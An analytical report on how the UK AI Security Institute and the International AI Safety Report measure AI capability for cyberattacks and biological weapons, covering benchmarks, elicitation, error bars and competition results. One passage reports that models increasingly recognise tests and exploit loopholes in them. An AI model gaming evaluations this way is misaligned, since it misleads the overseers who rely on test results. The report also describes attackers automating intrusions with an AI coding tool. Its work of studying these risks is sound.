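# Government trend reports on AI attack capability: the UK AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report

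## Who publishes these reports and how they measure capability

Government trend reports on AI attack capability track how well the most advanced AI models perform tasks that could help an attacker, and how quickly that performance changes. Most of these tasks involve either breaking into computer systems or the biology and chemistry needed to make weapons. The models are general-purpose systems like those behind chatbots, and researchers call the most capable ones at any given time frontier models.

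The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, and in December 2025 it pooled two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (the Trends Report). The *International AI Safety Report* (the International Report) is a recurring survey of published evidence, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government backs both. Readers of these reports often also want to know whether AI is helping attackers more than defenders.

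### The AI Security Institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the UK government announced in April 2023. Developers did most of the testing of advanced models at the time, and outsiders could not verify the results. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to run the tests, since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Michelle Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the Prime Minister had announced a permanent AI Safety Institute on 26 October. The government published the institute's founding paper on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

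In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The government specified that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. Writing as the institute's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) linked the new name to a clearer and more focused remit.

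The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, started with £100 million. AISI's current "About" page lists funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff.

AISI's tests depend on access to private companies' models. The leading developers had pledged priority access to the Taskforce in 2023, and *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government's launch statement, gave the institute the first task of having tests ready before the next generation of models came out. By its third progress report, the institute had begun testing models before their release. A developer gives AISI a connection for sending requests to a saved version of the model and receiving its replies. AISI gets some of these versions before public release, and some have different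 safeguards (the developer's measures against harmful use) from the public product. AISI often cannot retrain the model for a particular purpose, as a determined attacker might. It has no regulator's powers, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. By the end of 2025, Beaumont wrote, AISI had tested more than 30 models and was working with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

Those 30 models are not a random sample of the market. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it lacked the capacity to test every release. It chose models by their estimated risk, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

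The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept most of its results out of public view for two years. It published some, including headline findings from an April 2024 exercise on publicly available models, but acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had shared its results primarily within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and public understanding as the reasons for publishing the Trends Report, and adds that the findings will inform policy and work with developers.

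The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains only a selection of pooled results. It doesn't name models or companies, and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. In 2024, AISI gave another reason for secrecy, which is that a developer who knew the method could game the test. Both reasons are sound, but the secrecy prevents outside researchers from rerunning the tests or checking which model sits at which point on a curve.

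### The International AI Safety Report

The second publication came out of the same summit at Bletchley, where countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it. Under the plan in AISI's founding paper, the writers would summarise the best existing research and produce no new material. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit of May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

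About 30 people write the International AI Safety Report. The usual figure of more than 100 experts includes advisers and other contributors. For the second edition, outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, civil society and industry reviewers, and an Expert Advisory Panel (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The panel's members were nominated by 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and by the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to accept. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies whose models the report assesses could comment on the draft but did not control it.

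The International Report makes no policy recommendations. It aims to help with what it calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government can act too early on weak evidence or too late on strong evidence. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. It still covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, but drops subjects such as copyright and environmental impact.

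The team issued two short Key Updates between the editions because the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, as it explained in an opinion piece for the news site Transformer. Transformer quoted the explanation again in its interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The Australian Government, which had a representative on the panel, dates the updates to 15 October and 25 November 2025 in *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025).

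The main publications, in order:

- January 2025: International Report, first edition
- 15 October 2025: first Key Update, on capabilities and risks
- 25 November 2025: second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management
- 18 December 2025: AISI's Trends Report
- 3 February 2026: International Report, second edition
- During 2026: AISI's follow-up results, mostly on cyber capability

### Two kinds of evidence and one secretariat

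The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results from its own tasks, run by its own staff. The International AI Safety Report presents a selection of findings that others have published, which may come from universities, companies or government institutes, including AISI.

AISI can test successive models on the same tasks, which makes it possible to track a trend, but readers have to accept the tasks without checking them. The International Report cites sources that anyone can look up, and it can draw on records of real attacks, which laboratory tests cannot provide. However, the studies it cites tested different models on different tasks at different times. If one edition cites a low score and the next a high one, part of the difference may come from the choice of studies.

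The two publishers are also linked. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) states that the report's secretariat sits in AISI and provides operational support. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at AISI and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) has a similar list. Bengio and the independent writers had full discretion over the text, so these links do not show that AISI steers it. But the government expected from the start that AISI's research would feed into the report. Where the International Report cites an AISI test, its agreement with AISI is not a second piece of evidence.

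### The basic tools

The simplest test is a question set. Testers write questions, collect a model's answers and mark them, usually with software. One early AISI set had 101 questions on microbiology, and the share that models answered correctly rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such scores are easier to interpret alongside an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions. Question sets are easy to repeat on every new model, but they test knowledge, and a person who knows a great deal about laboratory work can still fail when carrying it out.

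Testers often measure cyber skills with capture-the-flag tasks, a format from hacking competitions. For example, a tester might set up a practice website with a faulty login page and hide a line of random text, the flag, in a file on the server. The model passes if it gets past the login and returns the flag. Marking is automatic and hard to dispute because the model's answer either matches the flag or doesn't.

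Real intrusions rarely involve just one faulty page. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers in which the attacker must move from machine to machine, and an early mistake can block everything after it. A model might do well on separate capture-the-flag tasks and still fail in a range. One of AISI's ranges has nine flags, each of which takes a sequence of actions to reach.

Human uplift studies measure how much an AI model helps people do a task. The experimenters give one group access to a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. In one such study, AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model were more likely to produce a workable one. In earlier work with the security firm Trail of Bits, AISI had experts judge how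 well language models handled each stage of a cyberattack. That work had no comparison group of people working unaided, so AISI could not measure how much the models would help. It concluded only that they might help a novice with a limited number of tasks.

A model's test score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can work as an agent over many steps. A language model on its own only produces text, so when it writes a command, the scaffold has to run the command and return the output.

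Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, better scaffolds or more computing power. Over two weeks of elicitation on a single model, AISI staff rewrote the instructions, improved the tool for running commands and rearranged the agent for longer tasks. The same underlying model then scored nearly ten percentage points higher on AISI's cyber development tasks.

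Changes in elicitation can distort a trend line. The line rises faster than the models improve if testers get better at elicitation from year to year, and testers who put less effort into it miss what a patient attacker could get out of the same model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent can use changes both its measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. AISI acknowledges in the Trends Report that it may be underestimating the models' maximum capability, since it does not use as much computing power as it could during tests and does not always build a special scaffold.

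The International AI Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). A practice network has no security team watching it unless the testers add one, and a real laboratory has costs, delays and contaminated samples.

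### What a comparison of attack with defence would need

Most of the skills in these tests are dual-use, meaning that both attackers and defenders can use them. For example, finding a flaw in a program could help a thief break in or help the program's maker repair it. If models get better at finding flaws, their scores rise regardless of who is using them, so a rising curve alone can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

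Judging whether attackers or defenders are gaining an advantage as both use AI would require comparable measures of each side over the same period. Researchers could use time as the common unit, recording how many days attackers with AI take to turn a newly announced flaw into a working break-in and how many days organisations with AI take to install the repair, then repeating both measurements a year later. If the first number fell from ten to two while the second fell from thirty to twenty-five (invented figures), attackers would have gained. Unlike test scores, both numbers depend on how quickly people take up the tools, which varies between a bank and a village school.

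In February 2024 AISI wrote that more powerful AI would also strengthen defence, for example by helping to find and fix vulnerabilities. It called the relative pace at which offensive and defensive capabilities develop and spread a "key open question". Its misuse programme, however, set out to assess how far models lower the barriers for people who want to cause harm. AISI does test developers' safeguards, but even strong safeguards on one company's model do not protect a hospital from an attacker who uses another model.

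Before the 2026 International AI Safety Report came out, Bengio told Transformer that the ability of language models to help hackers had increased far faster than the ability to detect and block such use. He pointed to the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in cyberattacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group. He may well be right, but his claim compares two rates of change, and an incident like this doesn't show either rate. Checking the claim would require estimates, for at least two successive years, of how many attacks had help from AI and what share of those defenders caught.

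## How the International AI Safety Report tracked attack capability from January 2025 to February 2026

The International AI Safety Report, written by Yoshua Bengio's team, assessed AI capability in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons three times in just over a year: in its first full edition (January 2025), its first Key Update (October 2025) and its second edition (February 2026). Each may cite different studies, so readers have to compare the passages closely to tell whether the models improved.

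### How the writers choose evidence

The team stopped writing the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* on 5 December 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on evidence that had appeared before December 2025. Each edition came out about two months after its cut-off, shortly before an international summit. DSIT (2025), the UK's technology department, expected the first to inform talks in Paris, and the organisers announced that the second would inform talks at a summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Summit dates therefore affect which models an edition can cover.

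OpenAI announced its o3 model after the cut-off for the first edition, published in January 2025. Bengio added a note to that edition warning that o3 had clearly outperformed every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

The International AI Safety Report cites preprints, company documents and government forecasts as well as peer-reviewed work, and uses words such as "preliminary" or "strong evidence" to indicate the level of confidence in them. An asterisk marks a reference if an AI company published it, or if at least half of a preprint's authors work for one. The first Key Update warned that many studies on biological weapons lacked peer review or independent replication, but still used them.

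Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers run on successive models. Cybench, for example, consists of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Ristea and colleagues tested models on material from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The International AI Safety Report also cites the results of such contests directly, along with tests that developers run before releasing a model. It treats developers' precautions as evidence too, such as OpenAI's decision to raise its rating of biological risk from low to medium after testing its o1 model.

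Incident reports became much more prominent in the second edition. Its table of threat types cites 14 sources, 11 of them marked with an asterisk as company sources. Companies see misuse of their own products and may miss what happens elsewhere. A rise in reported incidents can also mean that companies have become better at spotting them.

When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report attributes each view to "some experts" and cites them. In the 2026 passage on biology, some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hold novices back. Others argue that general-purpose AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than internet access alone, and both views could be right. The passage doesn't include how many experts hold each view, and Bengio has final responsibility for the whole text. Readers can't tell whether a cautious sentence means that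 everyone found the evidence weak or that the group was split.

### What the three texts concluded

| Text | Domain | Headline judgement | Main evidence | Date of evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Cyber | Risk is growing but limited; models manage tasks of low and medium complexity | Share of software flaws detected rose from 21% (GPT-4o) to 79% (o1) | Models of May and September 2024 | Ristea and colleagues |
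| January 2025 | Biology and chemistry | AI lowers some barriers to weapons; real-world effect unclear | Evaluators rated o1's plans above those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time | Model of September 2024 | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Cyber | AI strengthens both threats and defences; full attacks still need human guidance | AI found 77% of planted software flaws and patched 61% | August 2025 | DARPA |
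| October 2025 | Biology | AI could soon help users develop weapons; evidence limited and contested | AI outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems in virology protocols | 2025 | Researchers without the company asterisk |
| February 2026 | Cyber | Strong evidence that criminals and states use AI; no fully autonomous attack reported | The same 77% result; an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work | August and November 2025 | DARPA; an AI developer |
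| February 2026 | Biology and chemistry | AI matches or exceeds experts on many benchmarks; effect on risk uncertain | The same virology result; a study in which AI gave people substantial help | 2025 | Researchers without the company asterisk; Anthropic |

The January 2025 judgement on cyberattacks distinguished finding flaws from breaking into networks. Models had become good at finding flaws when they could read source code. Breaking into a network was much harder for them, because the attacker starts with little knowledge of the target and one wrong character can make an attempt fail. On Cybench, the best score rose only from 10% to 17.5% between March and June 2024. Models working without guidance could not solve any task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

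By October 2025, the International AI Safety Report described AI systems that competed with top human teams in hacking competitions. It cited a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would almost certainly make cyber offence more effective by 2027. It also reported that defenders sometimes had only days to fix a flaw after it was disclosed. As in January, AI systems had significant weaknesses in carrying out a full attack without human guidance.

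Bengio and colleagues reported the same limit in February 2026. AI systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and could not recover from simple errors without help. Most of the new evidence was about attackers' use of AI. In November 2025, an AI developer had reported that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions. This is apparently the Claude Code case that Bengio had mentioned to Transformer. Bengio and colleagues were confident that attackers used AI, but remained uncertain whether it had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall.

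The numbers in these passages do not form a trend line. The 79% in the January edition is a single model's score on a benchmark that used material from the AI Cyber Challenge, while the 77% in the later texts comes from the final round of the contest itself, so the lower figure does not show that AI had stopped improving.

The figures for task length are also easy to misread. In October the International AI Safety Report said that AI could complete some coding tasks of more than two hours with 50% success. In February it said that AI could "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Capability had not declined between October and February. "Reliably" presumably means a higher success rate, and the length of task that a model can complete falls as the required success rate rises.

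Cybench offers better continuity because it appears in the charts of both editions. The 2026 chart adds three other tests:

- CyberGym, which asks models to trigger known flaws in real software
- HonestCyberEval, which tests whether models can exploit software automatically
- CyberSOCEval, which tests how well models analyse the behaviour of malicious programs

The last of these is a defender's task. A rising line on that chart therefore does not always mean a stronger attacker.

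### The evidence on biology and chemistry

The January 2025 findings on language models relied heavily on OpenAI's tests of o1. Evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions over ones written by PhDs 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4's. It identified errors in laboratory plans with 73% accuracy, up from 57%. However, its instructions often left out critical safety details, such as when to wear protective equipment. OpenAI had not assessed whether o1 would help a novice.

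The chart in that edition compares OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 with o1, released four months later. Accuracy on questions about releasing a biological weapon rose from 15% to 80%. The International AI Safety Report cautioned that the field had no standard benchmarks and that researchers did not consistently repeat the same tasks over time. A comparison of two models from one company is also too little to establish a rate of progress.

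In October 2025 the International AI Safety Report added the virology result, in which a model solved laboratory problems using knowledge that virologists considered rare, but its wording became more cautious in one respect. In January it had said that language models "can now" provide detailed plans for creating biological and chemical weapons. In October it said that AI systems "could soon" help users develop biological weapons, although a summary box in the same text said that leading models already assisted with relevant tasks. The models had not become weaker, so small changes in phrasing are a poor guide to changes in risk.

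A chart in the 2026 edition shows the best models' scores as a percentage of the expert baseline, so 100% means that a model equals the experts. The best models approach or exceed that level on several benchmarks. The chart's data all come from developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). The January 2025 chart shows the percentage of correct answers instead, so the two charts cannot form a single trend line.

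The strongest new evidence was a human uplift study by Anthropic. AI models without the relevant safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with having only the internet. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they used older models and few participants, some of whom may not have resembled real attackers. Bengio and colleagues called for larger studies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped fund one but had not yet reported results.

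Both editions also cover specialised biological tools, which are AI models trained on data about proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. By 2026 researchers had used one to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. A survey found that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had safeguards. These figures show how easy the tools are to obtain, but not whether someone without training could use one to cause harm.

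There is less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026 acknowledged that researchers had paid less attention to chemical risks, so the trend in this section is mainly about biology.

### The AI agent in the top 5% of teams

In the summary box on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent in "one premier cyber competition" identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, placing it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. They appear to have combined results from two competitions.

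The 77% comes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, explains that teams built autonomous systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real C and Java programs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 42 teams took part in the semifinals and seven in the final, where each received four hours of cloud computing time to work through 54 million lines of code. The finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws that DARPA had planted in the programs, or 77%, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted.

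The 77% was the combined result of all seven finalists, so any one system may have found far fewer flaws. Both Axios and the ACTION AI Institute, whose research went into one of the finalists, report it as a collective total. The first Key Update makes the same mistake, attributing the result to "one AI system". DARPA's own results page puts the share found higher, at 86%, with 68% patched. Those percentages would fit 54 and 43 flaws out of 63, so DARPA may have removed seven from the total.

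No human teams competed against these systems, and far fewer than 400 teams took part. The ranking matches a different event, the AI vs. Humans contest of March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes that contest. Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which ran it with the training company Hack The Box. The 403 registered teams had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

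The best AI agent solved 19 puzzles and finished 20th, in the top 5% of 403 teams. But only 158 teams solved at least one puzzle, and some of the others may never have started. Among those 158, the agent was in the top 13%. Three other AI agents also solved 19 puzzles but finished between 21st and 33rd, because the organisers ranked teams with equal scores by speed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by the best agent's developers, reports that it ranked 6th overall during the first three hours. The developers then paused it, so its final rank depended partly on when other teams caught up.

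Petrov and Volkov had made it easy for AI teams to take part. Participants could solve every puzzle on their own computer without contacting another machine. The organisers had also set the difficulty so that one of their own AI agents would solve about half of the puzzles. When four agents solved 19 out of 20, the test was too easy to show what the best agents could do.

Later that month, the same researchers entered AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger contest with 62 challenges, about two-thirds of which required interacting with external machines. The agent that had won the AI ranking in the earlier contest solved 20 challenges and finished 859th out of 8,129 teams. Palisade's agent based on Claude Code, which had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the earlier contest, solved 5. The researchers attributed the drop to its scaffold, which they had not designed for external machines, so the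 result does not show that the underlying model lacked the skill.

The ranking in the AI vs. Humans contest shows that AI agents could solve well-defined technical problems as quickly as strong human teams. The contest did not test whether they could choose a target, get in, move through the network and avoid detection, as a real attacker has to. Each puzzle had a known solution, nobody was trying to stop the player, and a wrong attempt had no consequences. The agents took little preparation. The whole prize pool was $7,500, and one entrant spent 17 hours developing an agent that solved 19 puzzles, an effort that an attacker could also make.

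The AI Cyber Challenge is a better measure of progress over time. By DARPA's count, teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the August 2024 semifinals and 86% in the final a year later. The contest tested defenders' work, since teams had the source code and had to repair the flaws, but an attacker could use the same skill at finding flaws to break into a system.

Elsewhere, the 2026 edition compares one AI system's results in two named competitions, which is more informative than a single rank in an unnamed one. The system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level contest, but failed to solve any challenge in the professional-level PlaidCTF.

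### The evaluation gap

The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns of an evaluation gap between tests and practice. Its capabilities chapter suggests that tests often overstate practical usefulness, though they can either overstate or understate attack capability.

Scores can be too high when a model has already seen the answers. In October 2025, the International AI Safety Report cited an analysis which found that models' output overlapped word for word with up to 35% of the problem text in a popular programming benchmark, compared with 18% for similar tasks. Scores can also mislead if testers give the model something an attacker would lack, such as the target's source code.

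Weak elicitation lowers scores. Petrov and Volkov cite InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking tasks on which earlier researchers had reported a success rate of up to 40% for GPT-4o. Another team raised this to 92% in five weeks by improving the agent built around the same model. Tests also count an attempt as a failure if the model completes most of a task but makes an error that a moderately skilled attacker working with it could fix.

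Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model might then behave differently after release, and testers could miss a dangerous capability.

The gap is hardest to close in biology. A cyber tester can build a realistic network and let a model attack it. Testing whether AI helps people make a biological weapon might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. They often withhold some of the results too. Nobody can check directly how well success on the substitute task predicts success with a weapon.

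The gap probably changes from year to year, which can distort the trend. A constant gap would have little effect, because every score would be wrong by a similar amount. Better elicitation and leaked test questions can both raise later scores, and tests can miss real progress when models recognise them.

### Whether the Key Updates kept pace

The team justified the first Key Update by arguing that the field was moving too fast for an annual report, and the cyber passages support this. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report stated that AI models "still cannot beat human experts" at attacks. Within two months, AI agents had outperformed most human teams in the AI vs. Humans contest, so the January edition was out of date for the rest of the year.

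The case is weaker for biology, where the main judgement stayed similar and the biggest change was in developers' behaviour. The January 2025 report cited one company that had raised its risk rating. By October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards as a precaution.

Some findings in the February 2026 edition were old when it appeared. The virology result came from o3, which Bengio had flagged in January 2025 as too new to assess. The report called o3 "a recent model", although its list of current systems included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The competition ranking was 11 months old at publication.

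The statements about what AI could not do were the most likely to go out of date. The International AI Safety Report stated that systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, and that no fully autonomous attack was known to have occurred in the real world. Both statements describe the evidence up to November 2025. AISI tested newer models on simulated network attacks during 2026, so neither statement is a safe guide to models from later that year.

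A third Key Update, which could have revised those findings, does not seem to have appeared by June 2026. The second came out before the second edition, and the Australian Government still counted only two since January 2025 on a page last updated on 1 June 2026. That wording may date from November 2025, however.

### Whose results the writers cite

The reports mark company sources with an asterisk, which gives a measure of how much the writers rely on developers. In the cyber passages, 9 of 29 cited works had the asterisk in January 2025, 3 of 20 in October 2025 and 32 of 92 in February 2026. In the biology and chemistry passages, 9 of 16 had it in October and 18 of 81 in February.

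These shares understate the influence of developers on the biology findings. Less than a quarter of the works in the 2026 passage come from companies, but those works include the uplift study with the strongest effect and all the data for the trend chart. Developers have the best access to their own models and can test versions without safeguards, but they also choose which results to publish. A company might gain from showing that its model is powerful or from playing down the model's dangers, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

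The cyber chart depends less on companies, as only one of its four benchmarks carries the asterisk. But Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, one of the two researchers behind HonestCyberEval, also belongs to the report's writing group, so one of the people selecting the evidence had also produced some of it. This does not make the result wrong, and specialists in a small field often have to cite their own work.

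The AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied none of the data for the four charts of AI performance in the cyber and biology passages of the International AI Safety Report's two full editions. AISI published its own Trends Report only after the second edition's cut-off. So if both publishers report rapid progress, they are not simply repeating the same measurements.

The two publishers are still not fully independent. AISI tests models from the same companies whose reports supply the biology chart in the 2026 edition. Agreement between the publishers suggests that different tests of similar models give similar results, but it cannot show whether the tests predict real attacks, because both publishers face the same evaluation gap.

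## How AISI's 2025 Trends Report built its cyber figures

In its Trends Report of December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) summarized two years of cyber tests in a chart with four lines, one for each level of task difficulty. The main result is that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. The significance of this rise depends on how AISI combined individual test runs into a single percentage.

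### From a test run to a line on the chart

The Trends Report covers large language models that developers released between 2022 and October 2025. The cyber tasks test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in code, get around cryptographic checks and develop malware. AISI describes enough of its method to reconstruct the steps:

1. A model attempts a task ten times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
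2. AISI divides the successes by the attempts. A model that succeeds three times out of ten has a success rate of 0.3 on that task.
3. AISI averages the success rates of all tasks at the same difficulty level. If a level had only three tasks, with rates of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.2, the model would score 0.5, or 50%.
4. AISI plots that score at the date when the developer first released the model.
5. AISI draws a step line showing the highest score that any model released up to each date has reached.

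Every task at a level counts equally, so the score depends on which tasks AISI chose. If five of six apprentice tasks involved faulty login pages, a model that was good at those would score well even if it could do little else. AISI describes the tasks in its summary charts as representative subsets of its full suite, but it doesn't give the number of cyber tasks at any level.

The dates on the chart are also easy to misread. AISI began running tests in November 2023, so it tested the models from 2022 at least ten months after their release. Testing old models later makes it possible to give every model the same tasks, but AISI doesn't specify whether it did so or changed the suite along the way.

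### The four difficulty levels

AISI grades each task by the skill and experience a person would need to complete it. The table combines the definitions in the report's glossary with the results. The quarters come from chart labels that appear in the PDF version but not in the web text.

| Level | Experience needed | AISI's examples | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of security, but some technical skill | Data analyst, engineer | Average success passed 20% in the last quarter of 2022 |
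| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | Under 9% in late 2023; passed 20% in the last quarter of 2024; 50% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or specialist knowledge of one area | Ransomware developers, analysts who monitor networks for attacks | Shown on the chart, with no figure in the text |
| Expert | At least 10 years | Veterans with deep knowledge of both attack and defence | A model completed a task for the first time in the second quarter of 2025 |

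The Trends Report defines "apprentice" in two ways. The glossary definition is one to three years of experience, but the list of milestones in the executive summary uses less than one year. Someone who reads only the summary would therefore think the 50% score refers to easier work than the glossary implies.

The levels also describe the tasks, not measured human performance. For biology and chemistry, AISI compared the models' scores with those of people with PhDs who answered the same questions. It gives no such baseline for the cyber tasks. Yet in the chart's title in the PDF, AISI states that AI models perform cyber tasks "as well as technical non-experts", which seems to mean that models solve most of the tasks it graded as suitable for such people. Real data analysts might score well below 100% on those tasks, and real apprentices might score above or below 50% on theirs.

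The best score at apprentice level took about a year to rise from under 9% to just over 20%, then reached 50% within three more quarters. AISI's chart uses a separate symbol for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AISI thinks better reasoning and better scaffolds likely reinforced each other, but the chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

AISI reports that in 2025 it tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task, but gives no success rate in the text. This is a different kind of figure from the 50%, because one success is enough to reach the milestone. If the suite had ten expert tasks (an invented number), a model would make 100 attempts at them, and even with a 1% chance per attempt it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The result is still informative because no earlier model had managed it, but it doesn't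 mean that models could do an expert's job.

### What the error bars measure

AISI adds error bars to its charts where it considers them relevant. For each model, it calculates the standard deviation of the task success rates, which measures how widely they spread around their average. It then divides by the square root of the number of tasks:

standard error = standard deviation of task success rates / √(number of tasks)

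Suppose a level has ten tasks, and a model always solves five and never solves the other five. The average is 0.5. The standard deviation is about 0.53, and dividing it by √10 gives a standard error of about 0.17. An error bar of one standard error each way would run from 33% to 67%.

The formula treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool of possible tasks, so this error bar shows how much the score might have changed if AISI had written different ones. Halving it would take about forty tasks. Running each task a thousand times instead of ten would not shrink it, because the success rates would still be 0 and 1.

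A model can also reach the same average by having a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Its success rates on individual tasks would then all be close to 0.5, varying slightly by luck, and the standard error would be only about 0.05.

The difference between these two patterns matters a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying. If a model has an even chance on every task, the attacker has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of solving any given task within ten attempts. If the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, even a thousand attempts would leave that half unsolved. AISI's 50% is compatible with either pattern or a mixture. AISI could have shown which it was by publishing the success rate for each task, without describing the tasks.

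The formula also treats each task as an independent observation, as AISI acknowledges, but tasks that need the same skill tend to succeed or fail together. If the ten tasks were really five pairs of near-copies, the true uncertainty would be about 40% larger than the formula gives. AISI's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows that in May 2025 the institute introduced HiBayES, a statistical framework that accounts for such groupings in test results, but it used the simpler formula for the Trends Report.

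The other weakness works in the opposite direction, because the error bars can make a comparison between two models look less precise than it is. Suppose an old model solves five of ten tasks, and a new model solves the same five and a sixth. The scores are 50% and 60%, each with a standard error of about 16 or 17 points, so the bars overlap almost completely. But when two models attempt the same tasks, the luck of which tasks AISI chose affects both, and comparing them task by task is more precise. In this example, it reduces the standard error of the difference from about 23 points to 10. AISI sensibly warns readers not to read too much into small differences between data points, but overlapping bars don't show that two models are equally capable.

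### Why a best-so-far line tends to run high

A best-so-far line can never fall. If four models released one after another score 20%, 35%, 30% and 50%, the line rises from 20% to 35%, stays there when the third model scores 30%, and then rises to 50%. This is a reasonable way to show what was available to a well-informed attacker, who would choose the best model, but a poor way to show whether new models are usually better than old ones, because a year of weaker models would look like a plateau.

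Luck also raises the line, because the line shows the highest score. Suppose five equally good models each make ten attempts at each of ten tasks, with an even chance of success on every attempt. Chance would move each model's score by about 5 points in either direction. The average of the five scores would be close to 50%, but the highest would typically be about 56%. With ten equally good models, the highest would be about 58%. Testing more models is therefore likely to raise the line even if none of them is an improvement.

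More repeats help with this problem. With 100 attempts per task, the highest of the five scores would typically be about 52%. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

Luck affects the slope of the line as well as its height. If AISI tested more models of similar strength in 2025 than in 2023, the line would overstate performance more in 2025, and progress would look slightly too fast. The Trends Report does not give the number of models tested each year, so the size of this effect is unknown. But luck adds only a few points to a score, so it is unlikely to explain much of a rise of more than 40 points. AISI's own work on scaffolds also suggests that it may have underestimated the models by more than those few points.

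### Two weeks of work on the scaffold

In its two-week elicitation experiment, the AI Security Institute compared a new scaffold with its best previous one. Both used the same underlying model and had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). The new scaffold scored 9.8 percentage points higher, with 15 attempts at each task compared with 10 for the old one.

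The gain in token efficiency was larger. To solve 25% of the tasks, the best scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens that AISI's non-optimised scaffold used. An attacker who pays by the token would get the same result for roughly an eighth of the price.

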